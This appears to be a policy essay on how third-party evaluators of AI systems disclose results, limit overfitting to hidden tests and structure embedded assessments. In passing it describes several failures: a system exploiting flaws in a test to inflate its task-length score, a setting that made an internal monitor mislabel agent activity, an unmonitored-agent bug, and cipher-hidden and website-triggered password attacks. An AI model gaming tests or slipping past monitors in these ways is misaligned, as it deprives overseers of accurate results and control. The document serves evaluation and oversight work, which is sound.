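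Evaluators can test whether a developer's repairs work broadly by inventing a new type of attack after the repairs are made. They could also withhold one whole type of failure they have already found and see whether the developer's other repairs happen to fix it. That would be a good test of much the same thing, but it would leave a known fault in place.

### When to disclose everything

The evaluator should report both password failures immediately. The harm is serious, and any website the assistant visits might trigger it. In general, if people are already using the system or soon will be, and waiting for a better test could lead to serious harm, the evaluator should disclose every case. The agreement should specify who decides whether a fault is urgent.

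Full disclosure uses up the test cases, but replacing all 60 would cost $6,000 at the $100 per item assumed earlier, which is small compared with the harm. The evaluator can write new cases while the developer works on an emergency fix, then use them to test the fix. For the password fault, the evaluator might build 30 new websites that try to obtain the password in different ways, and keep only those that obtain it from the old version.

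The developer may want to announce a fix as soon as the system passes the disclosed cases, but the evaluator can then confirm only that the reported attacks no longer work. If the system also passes ten tests of the cipher fault that the developer hasn't seen, the evaluator could report that result and add that up to about a quarter of such attacks might still succeed.

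## Writing the disclosure terms

Before testing starts, the evaluator and the developer should agree in writing on who will receive which results, how precise the results will be and how often they will be sent. Once a score exists, a disappointed developer has a reason to ask for more detail, and an evaluator that decides case by case will find it hard to treat all developers alike. Official and industry guidance is useful on who should receive what, but it includes little about developers who return for repeated testing.

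### Three audiences

The Government of Canada wrote its guidance for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Canada, the UK, the US and the European Union. The guidance recommends openness by default, with evaluators publishing at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty in the result, and any conflicts of interest. How much more detail they should give depends on the audience.

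| Audience | What it should receive | Example: a test that found jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Enough to understand the result, but nothing that helps misuse | A general description of the test |
| Trusted bodies, such as governments | More sensitive information, under controls | The jailbreak methods, sent securely |
| The developer | Detailed findings, including vulnerabilities | The jailbreak methods, sent securely |

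The Canadian guidance also advises evaluators to withhold a large share of their test items. Releasing even part of a test is risky because developers can use the released items to generate similar training data. Evaluators have not yet settled how much to withhold.

These recommendations suit a developer who receives one report. If a developer submits twenty versions and gets detailed findings on each, the evaluator loses its protection against overfitting even though it followed the guidance. Withholding test items is meant to prevent contamination, but a developer can still overfit by adjusting its system in response to the scores alone.

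The guidance recommends reporting confidence intervals, which can reveal a score that an evaluator has rounded. In its example, a system gets 83 of 100 questions right, for an interval of 74% to 89%. With the standard Wilson formula, no other score out of 100 produces those two endpoints, so an evaluator that reports "85%, with an interval of 74% to 89%" has revealed the exact score. The evaluator should instead calculate the interval from the rounded score, which gives 77% to 91%, and widen it slightly to allow for the rounding.

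### Guidance written for a single test

The AAIMES Network's best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, comes closer to the problem of repeated scores. Evaluators often adjust their prompts and settings to get the best performance from a system. The document tells them to do this on 70% to 80% of the items and to use the rest only for the final result. It calls reporting results on the items used for tuning one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

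A developer who changes its system after seeing a score creates the same problem, but the rule covers only the evaluator's own adjustments. Applying the percentages literally would also leave only about 250 of 1,000 items for final results, which would raise the counting bound after ten pass-or-fail reports from 7 points to 15. The document calls its percentages a rule of thumb, so an evaluator could instead tune on 200 items and keep 800, for a bound of 8 points.

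Much of this advice builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency took public comments on the draft until March 31, 2026, and adoption is voluntary. Drawing on the draft, the network's document recommends that evaluators mark every system's answers in the same way, but it allows prompts to differ between systems when the aim is to measure each one's best performance. It also recommends keeping full logs of each run, including the model version and settings. An evaluator that keeps such logs can easily add a record of what it told the developer.

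Industry guidance concentrates on whether results are valid. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends private or newly written tasks and asks evaluators to report how they checked for cheating, contamination and faulty questions. In its example, GPT-5.4 seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after the evaluator disqualified successes that exploited flaws in the test.

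OpenAI also wants reports to state how many attempts the system had at each task. Readers can use that number to judge how hard the evaluator pushed one version, but they also need to know how many earlier versions received scores on the same items, so reports should give both numbers. An evaluator could follow the whole playbook and still send a developer 40 exact scores on a 1,000-item test, which would leave a counting bound of 37 points.

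### Evaluators with desks inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work in a company's offices with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for these arrangements and proposes terms for them. It focuses on risks from AI agents that companies use internally, which outsiders can't easily assess by sending prompts to a finished model.

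METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the first two assessments, working with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on the second. It reported a third, also with Redwood, on October 22, 2026.

| Company | Time on site | What the evaluators examined |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | One person for three weeks | Systems that monitor internal AI agents |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Three people over six days | How agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack |
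| OpenAI, reported in October 2026 | Two people for three weeks | A system that monitors models for misaligned behaviour |

The Anthropic assessment shows why evaluators should disclose some findings in full and at once. METR found that changing a single setting made Anthropic's system mislabel its agents' activity, which made monitoring much less likely to cover that activity. METR considered this far from obvious to anyone without knowledge of the company's systems. It also found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours.

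Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed to hosting evaluators with ongoing access, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised independent evaluators access like an employee's. Ongoing access would go considerably further than METR's October exercise at OpenAI, which lasted a fixed three weeks. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on October 20 and November 5.

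Charnock and colleagues assume that evaluators will give the company their full private findings before publishing anything, as METR did in the first two assessments. This works well when the evaluator is looking for flaws in a monitoring system, because the evaluator can search for new flaws after the company fixes the old ones. It works less well with a fixed set of test items. For example, Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies in early pilots could run evaluators' tests on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. The company would then hold the items and could score as many checkpoints as it liked. An evaluator should treat any test it hands over as practice material and keep a separate hidden test for the final model.

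Ongoing access also makes reports harder to count, because an evaluator who attends the engineers' meetings may let results slip in conversation. Embedded evaluators who also run a hidden test should not share its results with colleagues who work with the company's engineers.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely look bad, and the evaluator would say whether any removal affected its conclusions. The OpenAI investigation gave the company more power, because it could remove any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the work. In response, METR stated in a notice, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

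Every agreement should require a notice like this. The notice can't show whether evaluators softened their conclusions to protect future access, so the agreement should also fix the length of access in advance and forbid payments that depend on the findings.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that an assessment took place. The clause might persuade more companies to take part, but those with the worst results would have the most reason to use it. If ten companies took part and the worst four blocked publication, readers would see six fairly good reports.

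### Who checks the evaluator?

Keeping a test secret makes it harder for developers to tune their systems to it, but also hides the evaluator's mistakes. Critics of hidden tests point out that readers can't inspect the questions, repeat the marking or tell whether the evaluator favoured a client.

Publishing more doesn't guarantee that anyone will check, however. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Of all the results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Evaluators can report those settings without revealing any hidden items, so secrecy doesn't justify omitting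 them.

Conflicts of interest are harder to fix with better paperwork. ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* discusses Scale AI, which sells training data and also runs private leaderboards. Its customers included OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it ranked. The post proposes that evaluators disclose publicly their financial ties to the companies they rank.

The post also tests whether an evaluator can unintentionally favour its clients. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for two companies that each sold training data and judged models. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate model on each set. Both GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two trained models' responses to 805 new questions.

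| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

The two judges disagreed by nearly 12 points, and each favoured the model trained on its own answers. On a rating scale like Chatbot Arena's, the choice of judge changed each model's rating by 44 points. The judges were AI systems, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be among human experts. But it does show that a financial statement isn't enough when the same people write training data and mark tests. The agreement should keep those jobs separate.

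FrontierMath shows how undisclosed ties can damage trust in a hidden test. Epoch AI, a research institute, released this set of very hard mathematics problems in late 2024. That December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above earlier systems. Readers then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this either.

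Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, but acknowledged that it should have pushed harder for openness. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that it was setting aside problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. None of this showed that OpenAI had misused its access, but other companies were competing on a test whose answers OpenAI had, and they couldn't check how it used them.

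The set-aside problems were a sensible remedy but a weak check. With, say, 50 of them and 250 others, a system that scores about 25% would have to fall to around 6% on the set-aside problems, a gap of about 19 points, before the evaluator could reliably detect the difference. A written ban on training, published along with the funding before anyone received a score, would have cost nothing and answered more of the objections.

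Companies can also distort a comparison by giving evaluators different amounts of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes testing periods ranging from less than a week before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

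An evaluator should publish with every safety result how much time and access it had, and shouldn't rank systems that it tested under very different conditions. If two systems are equally dangerous, the one whose company allowed less testing will probably look safer. For example, if both produce a serious failure in one of every 500 attempts, an evaluator has an 86% chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 attempts, but a 33% chance in 200.

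### Keeping both sides' secrets

Evaluators need access to systems that companies want to protect, and companies want to supervise outsiders who have access. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* explains how this supervision can expose the test. A company may want to watch what an evaluator does to check that it stays within agreed limits, and anyone watching can read the questions. A company that hosts its own model can promise not to store the evaluator's prompts, but the evaluator usually can't verify that.

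Companies have reason to worry about evaluators' security too. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

The paper considers three ways to protect both sides.

| Approach | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted intermediary | A neutral body sees everything and tells each side only what they agreed | Both sides have to trust it, and the company gives up some control |
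| Cryptography | A mathematical proof confirms a result without revealing the data behind it | The designs so far protect the company and let it see the whole audit |
| Secure hardware | The model and the test meet in a sealed part of a chip | An early demonstration handled only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture |

An intermediary is the only one of these options that an evaluator could arrange soon. None of them would prevent adaptive overfitting, but an intermediary could also count submissions and verify marks confidentially.

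Embedded assessments make it harder for evaluators to keep test items hidden from the company. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend security measures that include company-owned computers and activity logs. These protect the company's secrets by letting the company see the evaluator's work, so evaluators shouldn't bring hidden test items on site.

Letting companies see more can also improve an evaluation. Anthropic staff reported that after they read the results of an early audit by METR (then called ARC), they realised they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour if they had known its approach. Evaluators can get most of this help by asking the company to check their prompts and settings on practice items before the hidden test begins.

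### A policy for a 1,000-item ranking

No institution has adopted or tested the two policies that follow. They are inferences from the evidence and calculations above, and evaluators with different tests should recalculate the numbers.

The first is for an annual public ranking of AI systems on 1,000 hidden items, in which some developers may use automated agents. All developers have the same closing date, and the evaluator publishes all the scores on one day.

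| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Precision | During development, the developer learns only whether a version beats its best so far by more than 2 points. The evaluator rounds the final score to the nearest 2 points. |
| Breakdown | Three categories of about 333 items each, rounded to the nearest 5 points. The developer receives one privately after its first submission, and the public receives one with the final score. |
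| Item access | The evaluator publishes 50 extra items at the start, chosen at random, with answers and marked responses. It releases the 1,000 scored items after the round. |
| Submission cap | Ten per company, including the final version and any versions from subsidiaries or contractors. |
| Appeals | A confidential reviewer hears them in the two weeks between the closing date and publication. |
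| Equal treatment | Every company gets the same dates, cap, budget and reports, including companies that fund the evaluator. |
| Log of disclosures | The evaluator records every result, remark and error message that reaches a developer, with the date and recipient. |
| What the public is told | The score and its interval, the number of submissions, the system's settings, who paid for the test, and who has seen any hidden items. |

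A developer receives one breakdown and eight yes-or-no answers before it has to choose its final version. With three category scores that can each take 21 values, the counting bound is

√((3 ln 21 + 8 ln 2 + ln 40)/2,000),

or just under 10 points. To cover 20 companies at once with the same 5% risk, it rises to a little over 10. Leaving out the early breakdown would lower the bound for one company to about 7 points, which would suit developers who have plenty of similar data of their own.

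These figures are worst cases. Picking the highest-scoring of ten versions that are all 70% accurate would add only about 2 points to the score, even if the versions' errors were independent.

Publishing every score on the same day prevents companies from adjusting their systems in response to rivals' results. Holding appeals after the closing date lets the reviewer explain what was wrong without helping anyone improve a submission. Developers won't have item-level results to dispute, but they can ask the reviewer to investigate a suspected fault, such as the scorer rejecting answers for their format. The reviewer should also check 100 random marks and correct every system's score if it finds a fault.

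The evaluator should write another 250 items and keep them in reserve. After the closing date, it can score the leading systems and a few older ones on these items, which are enough to detect overfitting of about 8 points for a system that scores around 80%. At $100 an item, all the items for the round would cost $130,000, or $6,500 for each of 20 companies. An evaluator that can't afford new items every year could reuse some, but the earlier submissions would then count towards the next round's cap.

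### A policy for a pre-release safety test

The second policy is for a safety test of an assistant that a company plans to release. The developer needs to see failures to fix them, so the terms protect the retest instead of the first result.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Precision | The first report gives the number of failures and attempts for each type of failure. Retests give only a pass or fail for each type. |
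| Breakdown | By apparent cause, such as requests hidden in ciphers, with an explanation of each. |
| Item access | The developer receives full transcripts of ten randomly chosen failures of each type. The evaluator keeps 40 for retests. It discloses every urgent failure in full within 24 hours. |
| Submission cap | Three retests for each type, then a new set of cases. |
| Appeals | A reviewer with security clearance decides within five working days. Urgent repairs don't wait for the decision. |
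| Equal treatment | Every company gets 20 working days of testing, the same budget of attempts and the same number of retests. |
| Log of disclosures | The evaluator records each transcript, result and conversation about the failures, and who received it. |
| What the public is told | The types of failure found, which repairs passed, how many retests they took, what remains unresolved, and how much access the evaluator had. Attack methods that still work stay private. |

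The evaluator keeps 40 cases of each type to allow for three attempts. If a repaired system still fails one case in ten, it has about a 1.5% chance of passing all 40. Over three such repairs, the chance that at least one passes is under 5%, compared with 72% if there were ten cases. The evaluator should choose cases that the old version fails every time, and replace any that it later reveals to explain a failed retest.

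Under this standard, a repair that leaves only one failure in 100 cases would still fail a given retest about a third of the time. That strictness is reasonable for a dangerous fault. For a milder one, the parties could agree in advance to let a version pass with one failure, but the evaluator would then need about 60 cases for similar protection.

To catch repairs that are too broad, the evaluator could choose 50 harmless requests of each type that the old version answered properly and require the new version to answer at least 45 of each type. A repair that made the assistant refuse one in five requests of a given type would fail this check about 95% of the time.

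Collecting 50 failures of one type may be expensive. If one request in five produces the failure, the evaluator must write about 250 requests, which costs $25,000 at $100 each. The evaluator can reduce the cost by generating variations automatically, if they differ in more than wording. For rare or obvious faults, it may have to accept a smaller retest and state the larger uncertainty.

The evaluator should decide which failures are urgent, since the company has an interest in calling them minor. It should report those to a named senior employee responsible for safety, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend, and go to the company's board if the response is inadequate. The agreement should also name a government body that the evaluator may contact if people are in immediate danger and the board does nothing.

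The company may still release the assistant before the last retest. In that case, the evaluator should publish its statement on the day of release, listing the repairs it hasn't checked. The company can correct factual errors in the statement and remove dangerous details, but it can't delay publication.
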